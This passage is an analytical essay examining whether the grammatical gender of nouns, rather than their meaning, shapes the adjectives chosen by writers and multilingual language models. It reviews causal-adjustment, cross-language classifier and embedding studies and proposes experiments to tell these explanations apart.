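A permutation test can't show where the association comes from. Shuffling the nouns' genders might make *libertad* (freedom) masculine and *martillo* (hammer) feminine. This breaks any link between gender and adjectives, but also the link between gender and meaning. An association that came entirely from meaning would therefore pass the test as easily as one that came from gender. The researchers say they don't know whether gender causes writers to choose particular adjectives, or whether the pattern has anything to do with stereotypes.

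Kann (2019), in *Grammatical Gender, Neo-Whorfianism, and Word Embeddings*, reached a more negative conclusion. She trained word embeddings on Wikipedia in nine languages and used a neural network to predict the gender of inanimate nouns such as "eye", "lake" and "circle". With the original text, the network beat the majority baseline by up to 30 percentage points. When she reduced the surrounding words to dictionary forms, it never beat the baseline significantly. She took this as evidence against Boroditsky's claim.

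This failure is weak evidence, because the network should have beaten chance even if writers paid no attention to gender. Embeddings represent meaning, and meaning is related to gender in most of the languages that Williams and colleagues tested. Kann's test probably wasn't sensitive enough to detect even that relationship. It used at most a few hundred nouns per language, and the majority baseline is hard to beat, as the Italian result in the noun study showed. Kann also trained the network on a vocabulary that included words for people but tested it only on words for objects, so some of what it learned may have been useless in the test.

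### Holding meaning fixed

To separate the two explanations, Stańczak, Du and colleagues (2023), in *The Causal Influence of Grammatical Gender on Distributional Semantics*, drew a *causal graph*, a diagram in which an arrow means that one thing influences another. Theirs has three arrows:

- meaning → gender
- meaning → adjectives
- gender → adjectives

Boroditsky claims that a noun's grammatical gender influences the adjectives people use to describe it. An ordinary correlation between gender and adjectives also includes the influence of the noun's meaning on both. The researchers therefore asked whether writers would have chosen different adjectives if nouns had kept their meanings but had different genders.

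The ordinary probability of an adjective *a*, given gender *g*, is an average over nouns *n*:

P(*a* | *g*) = Σₙ P(*a* | *g*, *n*) P(*n* | *g*)

The *adjustment formula* changes only the last term:

P(*a* | do(*g*)) = Σₙ P(*a* | *g*, *n*) P(*n*)

The notation do(*g*) means that someone sets the gender to *g* rather than observing the noun's gender. The adjusted formula averages over all nouns, as if each had gender *g*, while the ordinary formula averages only over nouns whose gender is *g*.

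For example, suppose that half of all nouns are abstract, and that abstract nouns make up 75% of the feminine nouns but 25% of the masculine ones. Writers use "precious" for 10% of abstract nouns and 2% of concrete ones, whatever the gender. The ordinary probability of "precious" is then

- feminine: 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 2% = 8%
- masculine: 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%

"Precious" looks like a feminine word. With the adjustment, both genders get the same mixture of abstract and concrete nouns, so each has a probability of 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6%. The difference disappears because it came entirely from the nouns' meanings. If writers preferred "precious" for feminine nouns over masculine nouns with the same meaning, some difference would remain.

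Unlike the example, real text contains no masculine *libertad*, so the researchers had to estimate how writers would describe such a noun from how writers describe masculine nouns with similar meanings. They represented each noun's meaning as a list of 200 numbers, called a *vector*, and trained a neural network to predict adjectives from that vector and the noun's gender.

They made these vectors in two ways. One set came from word2vec, a program that learns embeddings from text. They trained it on Wikipedia articles with each word reduced to its dictionary form and all the adjectives removed, so that the vectors wouldn't already contain information about the words they wanted to predict. The other set came from WordNet, a database that links words by relations such as "is a kind of" and "is a part of". The results, in bits, were as follows.

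| Language | word2vec: ordinary | word2vec: meaning held fixed | WordNet: ordinary | WordNet: meaning held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.526 | 0.00012 | 0.412 | 0.00002 |
| Hebrew | 0.331 | 0.00080 | 0.423 | 0.00001 |
| Polish | 0.545 | 0.00017 | 0.533 | 0.0000009 |
| Portuguese | 0.413 | 0.00017 | 0.414 | 0.00009 |
| Spanish | 0.238 | 0.00005 | 0.418 | 0.00001 |

The ordinary mutual information between a noun's gender and the adjectives used with it is between 0.24 and 0.55 bits. Holding the noun's meaning fixed reduces it to below 0.001 bits in all five languages. Stańczak and colleagues conclude that gender has no meaningful effect on the choice of adjectives.

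In the abstract, they call the remaining relationship "near zero and insignificant", but their permutation test found it statistically significant in every language, with both kinds of vector. For that test, they retrained the network 10,000 times on shuffled genders and compared those results with the one from the real genders. They acknowledge the significance in the discussion and call the remaining relationship minuscule, which is a fairer description.

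It is hard to tell how small the remainder is. The permutation test used only 100 adjectives, and the average difference between real and shuffled genders ranged from about 0.0001 to 0.01 bits. Each difference was larger than the corresponding estimate in the table.

### Reasons to doubt the adjustment

The fall probably overstates how much of the association comes from meaning, because the ordinary values seem too high. They are roughly ten times those in *On the Relationships Between the Grammatical Genders of Inanimate Nouns*, and Stańczak and colleagues got similarly high values even when they used the earlier study's formula. For the four languages in both studies, the earlier study kept at most about 4,100 adjectives and at least 5,500 nouns per language, while Stańczak and colleagues had at least 30,000 adjectives and fewer than 1,000 nouns for their word2vec analysis.

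Rare adjectives inflate the earlier study's measure. An adjective that appears only once can appear with only one gender, so the formula counts it as predicting gender perfectly. Having few nouns also inflates it, because a few hundred masculine nouns and a few hundred feminine ones will differ in their adjectives partly by chance. The adjusted estimate uses the same nouns for both genders, which removes these chance differences along with the effect of meaning.

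The vectors are also poor measures of meaning. The researchers compared them with people's ratings of how similar pairs of words are. The correlation, which would be 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.31 and 0.46 for the word2vec vectors and between 0.09 and 0.36 for the WordNet vectors. The Polish WordNet vectors scored lowest, at 0.09, but left the least association behind. We would expect the opposite, because a poor measure of a confounder normally removes only part of its influence.

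Good control for meaning can't easily explain that result. One possible explanation is that 200 numbers are enough to identify a noun even if they capture its meaning badly. The network could then learn each noun's typical adjectives from its vector and give little weight to gender, which would make the estimated effect of gender too small. The researchers could check this by adding a known gender effect to the text and seeing whether their method detects it.

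A different objection is that gender may shape meaning. If Boroditsky is right, a noun's gender changes how people think about the object, which then affects the adjectives they use. Holding meaning fixed would remove this effect even though gender caused it. Xiao and Li give the example that literature associates the Spanish *luna* (moon, feminine) with softness and emotion, and *sol* (sun, masculine) with strength. They attribute these associations to cultural convention rather than grammar. But the convention may have started with grammar, since artists usually personify things as the sex that matches the noun's gender.

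The word2vec vectors could contain such associations, because Stańczak and colleagues removed adjectives from the text but kept verbs and other nouns. The WordNet vectors are less likely to contain them, since they come from relations such as the moon being a kind of satellite. The WordNet vectors left even less association than the word2vec vectors did, which is evidence against this objection. However, their poor quality makes the comparison less convincing.

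What nouns mean still seems the most likely source of most of the association in ordinary text. It probably also explains much of the classifier's accuracy, since language models learn from text like this. Nobody appears to have tested that directly for the adjectives a model generates. Testing it should be easier than it was with Wikipedia, because a researcher can choose which nouns the model describes, in which language, and how often.

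### Predicting Spanish gender from English descriptions

A researcher could ask the model to describe "bridge", "freedom" and hundreds of other nouns in English, then train a classifier to predict the gender of each noun's Spanish translation from its description. English nouns have no grammatical gender, so above-chance accuracy would suggest that meaning alone can predict Spanish gender. The researcher would then compare this accuracy with that of a classifier trained on Spanish descriptions of the same nouns, using the same training and test split.

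If the English and Spanish classifiers both scored about 62%, there would be no evidence that Spanish grammar contributes anything beyond the nouns' meaning. If the English descriptions gave 50% and the Spanish ones 62%, meaning would be an unlikely explanation, at least to the extent that English descriptions express it. If the English score fell in between, at 58% for example, the remaining four points might come from gender. Detecting a gap that small would require cross-validation.

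The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because English adjectives don't need machine translation and a small model may write better descriptions in English than in Spanish. Both differences would make the English descriptions more informative about meaning and could hide a real effect of Spanish gender. Repeating the test in a genderless language such as Turkish, with the adjectives translated into English as before, would reduce this problem.

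A multilingual model might also carry Spanish gender into English. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. They used *sparse autoencoders* to break the models' activations down into simpler components called features. For each language, they picked the 32 features that most influenced a representation probe for grammatical gender. One feature was among the 32 for all 15 languages with grammatical gender. This suggests that the models don't keep the gender systems of different languages entirely separate, but it doesn't show that the English word "bridge" activates Spanish gender.

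*Are Large Language Models the Future Crowd Workers of Linguistics?* (Ferrazzo, 2025) provides more direct evidence. Ferrazzo gave GPT-4o-mini Spanish sentences containing an English noun, such as *Ya estamos en __ plane* ("We are already in __ plane"), and had it choose between the articles *el* and *la*. For nouns that name objects, it chose the article that matched the noun's Spanish translation 96% of the time for masculine translations and 80% of the time for feminine ones. Bilingual people in the original experiment did so 89% and 62% of the time.

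So a model can attach Spanish gender to an English word when a Spanish sentence requires it, and a researcher can't rule out that it also does so when the prompt is entirely in English. If English descriptions predicted Spanish gender, repeating the experiment with a model trained only on English text would help show whether meaning was responsible, because that model would have had little chance to learn Spanish genders.

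In a related check, Mihaylov and Shtedritski compared the guesses of a classifier trained on all ten languages with the genders that native English speakers assigned to nouns. The two agreed 55% of the time for Mistral and 65% for Llama-2. The scores for each gender are all multiples of ten, which suggests that the test may have used as few as ten nouns per gender. If so, neither result would be distinguishable from chance.

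### Testing on opposite-gender nouns

Nouns with opposite genders in Spanish and German, which Boroditsky used with people, are especially useful with a classifier because they make the effect of meaning predictable. A classifier that responds only to meaning will give *puente* and *Brücke* the same label, which will be right for one and wrong for the other. Its accuracy over any number of such pairs will be exactly 50%, however closely meaning and gender are related in the rest of the vocabulary. A score reliably above 50% would have to come from a difference between the Spanish and German descriptions of the same things.

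This works only under certain conditions:

- One classifier must handle both languages. Separate classifiers could learn different rules about meaning, for example that fruits are usually feminine in Spanish. The Spanish classifier could then get *manzana* (apple, feminine) right without any effect of gender on the adjectives.
- The researcher must remove clues to the language. Otherwise, a single classifier could work out which language a description came from and apply a separate rule for each.
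- Half the pairs should be masculine in Spanish and feminine in German, and half the other way round. If every Spanish noun in the test were masculine, recognising the language would be enough to get a perfect score.
- The test nouns must stay out of the training set in both languages.

Mahajan and Durgin's selection procedure produced 82 suitable nouns for Spanish and German, which would give 164 descriptions. If the classifier guessed at random, its accuracy would fall between about 42% and 58% in 95% of tests. An accuracy of 55% could therefore easily be chance, while 62% would be unlikely to be. The ten languages in the noun study form 45 pairs, so a larger test should be possible.

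The nouns also have to mean the same thing, which can be hard to arrange. *Beyond Content*, a study of image generators, tried to hold meaning fixed by comparing gendered words with their English and Chinese translations. It used words whose grammatical gender conflicts with a stereotype, such as the feminine French word *sentinelle* (guard). Men appeared in 73% of the images for grammatically masculine words, compared with 22% for the English translations. Women appeared in 38% of the images for feminine words, compared with 28% in English.

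These are large differences, but some of the translations don't match. One of the masculine French words is *commérage*, which means gossipy talk, whereas "a gossip" in English is a person. The prompts also contained other gendered words, such as *un seul* and *engagé* for masculine nouns and *une seule* and *engagée* for feminine ones. The image generators could have responded to these words instead of the noun. A test with adjectives could avoid this by giving the model the noun alone, though the endings of Spanish nouns often reveal their gender.

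If the classifier scored clearly above 50% on well-matched pairs, and the researcher had ruled out artefacts of form, gender would be the leading explanation. If accuracy stayed near 50% in a large test, the original 62% would most likely have come from meaning or form.

### Giving invented nouns a random gender

The most direct way to separate gender from meaning is to assign gender at random. A researcher can't do this with *puente*, but can with an invented noun. For example, the prompt could define *trisque* as a tool for removing bark, and call it *el trisque* in one version and *la trisque* in another. The definition would otherwise stay the same and avoid words that agree with the noun. The model would then list adjectives for each version, and a classifier would predict the noun's assigned gender from them.

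In *Can Quirks of Grammar Affect the Way You Think?*, Phillips and Boroditsky (2003) did something similar with people, teaching English speakers the invented articles "sou" and "oos". Each article went with six objects and four people of the same sex. Forks and pears shared an article with the women for half the participants and with the men for the other half. Participants rated objects as more similar to people who shared their article (4.43 on a nine-point scale) than to people who didn't (3.79).

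Switching the classes rules out the objects' meaning as an explanation. But the experiment taught participants to group the objects with men or women, and they may have rated things as more similar only because they had just learned to group them. A language model also learns that *la* goes with both *mujer* (woman) and *mesa* (table), but it learns this from ordinary text rather than from a lesson just before the test, so the experiment with invented nouns is a more natural test.

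Language models can learn the gender of a new noun quickly. In *Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models*, Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2024) trained two small models on French text. They created each new noun by averaging the embeddings of two existing nouns with similar meanings and opposite genders, such as *bague* (ring, feminine) and *bracelet* (masculine). They updated the models' embeddings using one to ten sentences that revealed the new noun's gender, such as "I saw the ___" with *le* or *la* for "the".

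After one or two sentences, both models usually chose the right form of an adjective, such as *vert* or *verte* (green), although they had seen the noun only with an article. They did better with masculine nouns than with feminine ones, even after ten sentences. The experiment tested only agreement, so it doesn't show whether gender changed which qualities the models associated with the noun.

The same approach could test that with adjectives that have one form for both genders, such as French *fragile* and *solide* or Spanish *fuerte* (strong) and *elegante*. The researcher would compare each adjective's probability after the masculine and feminine versions of the same noun, with no need for translation. If *elegante* were consistently more likely after the feminine version, gender itself would be the cause, because everything else about the noun would be the same.

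A negative result would be less conclusive, because it would show only that the article alone doesn't noticeably change the description of an unfamiliar thing. Poems have often portrayed *luna* as a woman, but an invented noun like *trisque* has no such associations. If a model showed an effect for opposite-gender nouns but none for invented ones, it would probably have learned the associations of individual nouns from text, without applying a general rule that feminine things are elegant.

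## What does it mean when a classifier works in a language it was not trained on?

Mihaylov and Shtedritski also trained their classifier on descriptions from nine of the ten languages and used it to predict the gender of nouns in the tenth, leaving out each language in turn. On average, it was right 57.9% of the time with adjectives from Mistral and 59.1% with adjectives from Llama-2. They call this their most surprising finding and conclude that language models are "biased similarly" in different languages.

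Above-chance prediction of this kind is called *cross-language transfer*. It could occur without a shared bias, because the ten languages are related, the noun lists cover largely the same things, and every description passed through English. Transfer therefore doesn't settle the worry about noun meaning, even though a rule about Spanish fruits and fruit trees shouldn't help with Greek.

### How well the classifier transferred

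The last three columns of this table are simple calculations from the paper's figures. The final column repeats the balanced accuracy of classifiers trained and tested on the same language.

| Language | Accuracy | Accuracy, masculine | Accuracy, feminine | Majority baseline | Balanced accuracy, unseen language | Balanced accuracy, same language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 62.5% | 64.4% | 59.8% | 59.3% | 62.1% | 67.9% |
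| Czech | 60.6% | 70.6% | 43.5% | 63.0% | 57.1% | 59.3% |
| French | 54.8% | 50.3% | 57.3% | 64.0% | 53.8% | 56.3% |
| German | 58.6% | 73.1% | 46.0% | 53.4% | 59.6% | 61.1% |
| Greek | 60.6% | 47.8% | 75.3% | 53.3% | 61.6% | 70.2% |
| Hindi | 48.8% | 37.9% | 60.2% | 51.2% | 49.1% | 54.4% |
| Italian | 60.1% | 61.6% | 55.6% | 76.0% | 58.6% | 63.7% |
| Latvian | 51.7% | 81.2% | 29.7% | 57.3% | 55.5% | 62.5% |
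| Portuguese | 62.8% | 63.0% | 62.4% | 63.4% | 62.7% | 61.4% |
| Spanish | 58.8% | 56.7% | 60.1% | 51.0% | 58.4% | 63.8% |
| Average | 57.9% | 60.7% | 55.0% | 59.2% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

The classifier beats the majority baseline only in Bulgarian, German, Greek and Spanish. Balanced accuracy, which is the fairer measure here as it was for the same-language results, averages about 58%. The margin over chance is roughly two thirds of what the same-language classifiers had. The lower bound on information falls from 0.042 bits per noun to about 0.018.

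The classifier did no better than chance on Hindi, with an accuracy of 48.8% and a balanced accuracy of 49.1%. The paper is therefore wrong to include Hindi when it states that the classifiers work "better than random for Greek, Hindi and Latvian".

A small test set probably doesn't explain these results, because the researchers seem to have tested on all the nouns of the language they left out. In Latvian, the overall accuracy of 51.7% lies 42.7% of the way from the feminine score to the masculine one, so 42.7% of the test nouns must have been masculine, which is exactly their share of the full Latvian list. The shares calculated this way for Czech, French, German, Greek and Hindi also match the full lists to within half a percentage point, whereas a random tenth of each list would usually be off by several points. If the researchers did test on all the nouns, the Hindi score is well inside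 the 47% to 53% range expected by chance for 830 nouns, and the scores for the other nine languages are all more than three standard deviations above chance.

In Latvian, the classifier labelled 81% of the masculine nouns masculine, but also 70% of the feminine ones. In Hindi, it labelled about 60% of the nouns of each gender feminine. This may be because the model describes nouns slightly differently in each language, perhaps using more words for size or age in one than in another. That would push all of a language's nouns towards one side of the cut-off that the classifier learned from other languages.

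A measure without a cut-off, such as the *area under the curve* (AUC), would avoid this problem. The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen masculine noun a higher "masculine" score than a randomly chosen feminine one. It is 50% for guessing, and it stays the same if every noun's score rises by the same amount. The Latvian and Hindi results might both look better on this measure.

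### The similarity score

Before the transfer test, Mihaylov and Shtedritski compared languages in a more direct way. They took the adjectives that described at least 15 nouns in both languages of a pair, and listed the masculine share of each adjective's nouns separately for each language. The similarity score is the cosine similarity of the two lists, *x* and *y*:

S = Σ xᵢyᵢ / √(Σ xᵢ² · Σ yᵢ²)

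They report high scores among the Romance languages, the Slavic languages and German, and low scores for Greek, Hindi and Latvian.

Shares can't be negative, so even unrelated lists have a high cosine similarity. If the shares in the two languages, *x* and *y*, are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of *xy* is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 and the averages of *x*² and *y*² are both 1/3, so the score is about (1/4)/(1/3) = 0.75. Real shares probably cluster around the middle, which raises the score further. With an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.15, unrelated lists would score about 0.92.

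Subtracting each language's average share before computing the cosine would solve this. The score would then be an ordinary correlation, which is around zero for unrelated lists.

The low scores are also hard to interpret. Greek, Hindi and Latvian have the fewest nouns of the languages in the study, so an adjective will typically describe fewer nouns in them. If an adjective has no real link to gender, its masculine share will vary by chance by about 13 percentage points when it describes 15 nouns, but only about 6 points when it describes 60. More scatter lowers the cosine, so these three languages could score low just because their data are noisier.

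Mihaylov and Shtedritski found it puzzling that the classifier transferred to languages with low similarity scores. They suggest that the language model uses different adjectives in those languages but with similar meanings, which the word embeddings can capture. This is possible, but the classifier did not transfer to Hindi, so that case needs no explanation, and the low scores for Greek and Latvian may be partly noise.

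### A shared stereotype

The explanation in the paper's title is that the model associates masculine nouns with one kind of adjective and feminine nouns with another, in much the same way in every language. If the model associates "sturdy" with masculine nouns in Spanish, Czech and Greek, a classifier trained on Spanish and Czech will work in Greek. It should work even when no training noun named the same thing, or when a noun is masculine in Greek but feminine in the other languages.

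Research on stereotypes of people gives this explanation limited support. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on the same questions in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish. One question described a grandson and a grandfather trying to book a cab by phone and asked who was uncomfortable with the phone. Given no evidence either way, Llama-3.1-8B picked the grandfather in English, Spanish and Dutch but declined to choose in Turkish.

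Tumurchuluun and colleagues then switched off components of the models' activations that seemed to be involved in such answers. Only 6% to 18% of the components they evaluated had effects that counted as the same across languages, and that percentage depends on how strictly one defines "the same". Stereotypes about age or disability may also work differently from associations with grammatical gender. Still, a model trained on many languages doesn't automatically apply one set of stereotypes to all of them.

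### Inherited genders and familiar concepts

Alternatively, the classifier may identify the object from its description and reuse the gender of the object's name in the languages it was trained on. Spanish *puerta* and Portuguese *porta* both come from Latin *porta* (door), and all three are feminine. A language model might well describe a door as "wooden", "heavy" and "locked" in both modern languages. After translation into English, the two descriptions would look much alike, and a classifier trained on the Spanish one, labelled feminine, would classify the Portuguese one correctly.

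This needs two ingredients. The same concepts must appear in training and test, and the languages must tend to give them the same gender.

The researchers matched eight of the noun lists to the common German and Spanish words, which almost guarantees the overlap in concepts. When they left Portuguese out of the training data, for example, nearly every Portuguese noun still had a counterpart there. The main exceptions would be nouns whose only counterpart was a German neuter, since the researchers dropped neuters. The classifier got much less of this help in the same-language tests, because a language usually has only one common word for a concept such as "door".

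For the effect on accuracy, let *q* be the share of nouns that have the same gender in both languages and *c* the share of nouns whose concept the classifier recognises. If it guesses the rest by flipping a coin, its expected accuracy is

*cq* + (1 − *c*)/2

Suppose two languages give the same gender to 70% of nouns, and the classifier recognises the concept behind 39% of nouns and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is then 0.39 × 0.70 + 0.61 × 0.50 = 57.8%. This equals the average balanced accuracy in the transfer test, even though no adjective in this example is associated with gender.

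The 70% figure is too low for closely related languages and too high for more distant ones, at least on one short list of nouns. *Evolution of Gender in Indo-European Languages* (Foundalis, 2002) lists the genders of 84 common nouns in 14 languages. Leaving out the animals and a few unclear entries, Spanish and Portuguese have the same gender for 56 of 60 nouns, or 93%. For Spanish and German, 48 nouns are clearly masculine or feminine in both languages, and 28 of those match, or 58%.

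The more often languages agree on a noun's gender, the fewer concepts the classifier has to recognise to reach a given accuracy. If it looked up each Spanish noun in French, Italian and Portuguese and took a majority vote, it would be right for 52 of Foundalis's 60 nouns, with one tie. At that rate, it could reach its 58.4% accuracy on the Spanish transfer test by recognising fewer than a quarter of the concepts and guessing the rest. This explanation is less plausible for German. If a language agrees with German only 58% of the time, recognising every concept would give 58% accuracy, slightly less than the classifier achieved.

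McCarthy, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the Similarity of Grammatical Gender Systems by Comparing Partitions*, compared genders on a larger scale and left out people and animals. They used two lists of basic concepts, one with 69 inanimate nouns and one with 387, and the longer list covered 20 languages. Since some languages have two genders and others three, they couldn't just count matches. They measured how much information a noun's gender in one language gives about its gender in another, then adjusted for chance:

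adjusted score = (I − expected I) / (maximum I − expected I)

Here I is the mutual information between the two sets of genders, and the expected value is the average over random ways of sorting the same nouns. Random genders therefore score 0 on average, and a perfect match scores 1.

The Romance languages resembled one another in grammatical gender, and so did the Slavic ones, but languages from different branches were no more similar than chance would predict. McCarthy and colleagues could use the scores alone to reconstruct a family tree close to the one historical linguists accept. Romanian was a useful test because its speakers have lived among speakers of Slavic languages and Greek for over a thousand years. Its genders still grouped it with French and Spanish, which suggests that descent matters more than contact with neighbours.

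*Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) repeated the comparison for ten European languages with a better way of estimating information from small samples. The estimates fell (from 0.54 to 0.46 for Croatian and Slovak, for instance), but the same pairs remained significant: all the Slavic pairs, all the Romance pairs, and Bulgarian with Spanish. With 45 pairs compared, the Bulgarian-Spanish result could be due to chance.

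Genders inherited from a recent ancestor can't alone explain these results, because the noun classifier did no better on average on languages with close relatives in the training data. Balanced accuracy averages 58.8% across the six languages that had them (French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish in one group, Bulgarian and Czech in another) and 58.9% across German, Greek and Latvian, which had no relative that close. Greek scored 61.6%, while French, with three close relatives in training, scored 53.8%. The result for Hindi does fit inheritance, since it is the most distant from the other nine languages and showed no transfer.

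### Rules that several languages share

Training on some languages could help a classifier in another because of what the words mean. If several languages tend to put the same kinds of things in the same grammatical gender, the classifier can learn that tendency in some and use it in another, without recognising any particular concept.

In Foundalis's list, Spanish and German give the same gender to 15 of the 30 nouns for artefacts and natural objects, which is the average expected by chance. They give the same gender to 13 of the 18 nouns for abstract ideas, and 12 of those 13 are feminine. All the agreement beyond chance in this sample therefore comes from words like "justice", "freedom" and "friendship". A classifier that could tell abstract from concrete descriptions would transfer from Spanish to German. The noun study's lists of frequent words probably contain many more abstract nouns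 than a list of basic concepts does, so two languages could agree more often there.

Eighteen nouns are a small sample, but the pattern is unsurprising because abstract nouns tend to have feminine endings in both languages. This tendency could also help reconcile McCarthy and colleagues' result with successful transfer between branches, because basic vocabulary is mostly concrete.

Languages can share a rule that is not universal. *Quantifying the Semantic Core of Gender Systems* also compared the combinations of meaning features that best predicted gender in each language. These combinations were more similar in related languages, which the researchers attributed to common origin. So languages can inherit a tendency to make a class of words feminine, as well as the genders of individual words.

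A shared rule also doesn't have to involve ideas about men and women. Foundalis asked 20 Americans who spoke only English to call each of his 84 nouns masculine or feminine. They agreed closely, and all of them called "hammer" masculine and "happiness" feminine. But on average their answers accounted for only about 3% of the variation in gender in the 14 languages. If the rules that transfer were based on such intuitions, the answers should have predicted gender better.

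### The detour through English

Translation into English made transfer possible, but it could also have created some of the transfer. If gendered endings in several languages affect which English words the translation program chooses, a classifier can learn these traces of grammar from translated Spanish and use them on translated Portuguese.

If transfer depended mainly on gender endings, it should be weak in German, where bare adjectives have none. But balanced accuracy in German is 59.6%, above the ten-language average. Gender endings are therefore unlikely to be the main source of transfer, though they may contribute in other languages.

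The two examples in the prompt could also have caused the transfer, since in German, Bulgarian, Czech, Hindi and Latvian they probably paired "elegant" with a feminine noun and "sturdy" with a masculine one. If the examples had caused it, accuracy should have been higher in these five languages than in the other five, but it was lower, averaging 56.6% against 59.0%.

### Transfer between language families

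The strongest evidence for shared rules comes from languages with no known common ancestor. *Cross-lingual Embeddings Reveal Universal and Lineage-Specific Patterns in Grammatical Gender Assignment* (Veeman, Berdicevskis and colleagues, 2020) covers 24 languages. Twenty-two belong to the Indo-European family, as do all ten languages of the noun study, and the other two, Arabic and Hebrew, belong to the Afro-Asiatic family.

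The researchers used word embeddings that a program had aligned across languages, so that translations such as *puerta* and *Tür* lie close together. They trained a neural network to predict grammatical gender from the embeddings of nouns in one language, then tested it on nouns in another. They did this for all 576 pairings of training and test language, including each language with itself. This test, too, is closer to a representation probe, because the input was the noun's embedding rather than a description of the thing it names.

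Veeman and colleagues measured success as the accuracy above a random baseline:

baseline = Σ P(*g* in the training language) × P(*g* in the test language), summed over genders *g*

Within Indo-European, this margin shrank by about 5 percentage points for every 1,000 years since the two languages split, and the time since the split explained 43% of the variation. But transfer between the two families was also above the baseline on average, in both directions.

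Biological sex could explain some of that, since words for women are mostly feminine in both families. So the researchers repeated the test with only inanimate nouns, training on Arabic or Hebrew and testing on Russian, Czech, Polish, Slovak or Ukrainian. The network beat the baseline in eight of the ten pairs, all except Arabic to Polish and Arabic to Slovak.

The baseline weakens these results because it assumes that a network with no useful information would guess each gender in proportion to its frequency. Suppose 70% of nouns are masculine in both languages. Guessing in proportion would be right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). But a network that had learned only which gender is more common would score 70%, the majority baseline, which is 12 points above the random one, without using any information about individual nouns. Veeman and colleagues also found less transfer between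 languages whose genders occur in different proportions, as we would expect if some of the success came from learning which gender is more common. Balanced accuracy would show how much of the success remains without this effect.

The researchers caution that contact between speakers may have made some gender systems more alike, and that the study can't separate the effects of a noun's meaning from those of its spelling, because the embeddings contain information about both. Another problem is that they split the nouns of each language at random, so a noun in the test could have its translation in the training data. The decline over time within Indo-European could therefore reflect less agreement between languages on the genders of individual words, on the rules for assigning gender, or on both. Between families, the classifier has much less inherited agreement to use, so those results are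 more informative despite the weak baseline.

### Ancestry or matching categories?

Schröter and Basirat followed up this work in 2025 with a different emphasis. They argue that having the same gender categories matters most and that shared ancestry is secondary. They studied seven languages: Arabic, Beja (an Afro-Asiatic language spoken around the Red Sea), Danish, German, Greek, Italian and Russian.

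Classifiers trained on Arabic and Italian transferred best to other languages. The two languages belong to different families, but both have only masculine and feminine genders. The classifier trained on Danish, whose two genders are common and neuter, transferred poorly even to German, its closest relative in the sample. The Arabic classifier also worked fairly well on Beja, although the language model, mBERT, had no Beja in its training data. Arabic and Beja are distantly related and have been in contact, so this result has several possible explanations.

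The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the sample could hardly have shown an effect of close ancestry. It contains no pair as closely related as Spanish and Portuguese. Danish and German are the only two languages in it from the same branch of Indo-European, and they have different categories, so poor transfer between them doesn't show that ancestry is unimportant.

Veeman and colleagues studied many closely related languages, so they could examine gender categories and ancestry together. Matching categories help transfer, but ancestry still matters when the categories match. Among pairs of languages with the same categories, the type of gender system and the time since the languages split explained 74% of the variation in transfer. Their estimates imply a loss of about 6 points per 1,000 years since the split for pairs with only masculine and feminine, and about 5 points for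 pairs that also have a neuter.

The two studies also measure different things. Veeman and colleagues counted correct answers. Schröter and Basirat measured *usable information*, which is how much a simple classifier reduces uncertainty about gender:

usable information = H(gender without any input) − H(gender given the embedding)

They estimated the second term from the classifier's cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, and set negative estimates to zero. A classifier can therefore get a zero on this measure even when its balanced accuracy is above chance, if its cut-off is badly placed for the new language, as the noun classifier's was in Latvian.

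The embeddings differ even more. Veeman and colleagues gave each noun form one fixed embedding. Schröter and Basirat used embeddings that mBERT computed for nouns in real sentences, with their articles and adjectives. In *la mela* (the apple), the article already shows the gender. If mBERT represents "feminine" similarly in Italian and Arabic, a classifier can learn to recognize that representation in one language and then use it in the other. This would work even if every object had opposite genders in the two languages.

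There is some reason to think that this happened. Training on Italian gave more information about German gender than training on German did, and training on German or Russian gave nearly as much information about Italian as about the training language. Similarities in how the languages assign gender can't easily explain this, because the same object often has different genders in Italian and German. A common internal code for gender could explain it, and Brinkmann and colleagues found signs of one in larger models. Xiao and Li similarly caution that the directions they found in Spanish and French may partly reflect the masculine–feminine system the two languages share.

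So Schröter and Basirat's result is good evidence that a model can encode gender similarly across languages, but weaker evidence that languages sort things similarly. Distinguishing shared categories from shared ancestry helps little in interpreting the noun study, because its ten languages are all Indo-European and all had the same two categories after the researchers dropped neuter nouns.

### Tests that would tell the explanations apart

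The explanations differ on which nouns the classifier should get right. The table shows the balanced accuracy we would expect under each explanation if it alone accounted for the transfer.

| Source of transfer | Concepts absent from training | Nouns whose gender differs from the usual one | Unrelated language family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared stereotype | Above 50% | Above 50% | Above 50% |
| Recognised concepts with inherited genders | About 50% | Below 50% | About 50% |
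| Shared rules of meaning | Above 50% | Below 50% | Above 50% if the rules are widespread |
| Traces of form in the English words | Above 50% | Above 50% | Above 50% if adjectives show gender |

The researcher would hold out concepts as well as languages, by dividing the English concepts into ten parts. To test on Greek, the researcher would train the classifier on the other nine languages with one part removed, then have it predict the gender of the Greek nouns in that part only. If "door" is in the test, the training data must not contain a word for a door in any language. Near-synonyms and compounds such as "front door" should be in the same part as "door".

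Removing concepts also shrinks the training set, so the fair comparison is with a classifier whose training set has lost the same number of nouns at random. If balanced accuracy falls from 58% to about 50%, the original classifier was recognising concepts. If it stays near 58%, the classifier learned something more general, which could still be a rule about abstract nouns.

Scoring the classifier on nouns whose gender differs from the usual one in other languages separates a stereotype from a rule of meaning, and it needs no new training. For example, the words for "bridge" are masculine in Spanish, French and Italian, but German *Brücke* is feminine. A classifier that reuses the gender from other languages will tend to label it masculine.

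In the 70% example, a classifier that recognises 39% of concepts and guesses at random on the rest would get all the recognised nouns right when the languages agree on gender and all of them wrong when they disagree. It would score 69.5% on the nouns that agree, 30.5% on those that don't, and 57.8% overall. A classifier that detects a true association with the noun's own gender would score about 58% on both groups.

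Real results are likely to be a mixture, and a strong rule of meaning could hide a weak association with gender. The researcher could estimate both by fitting a model to the classifier's output for each noun:

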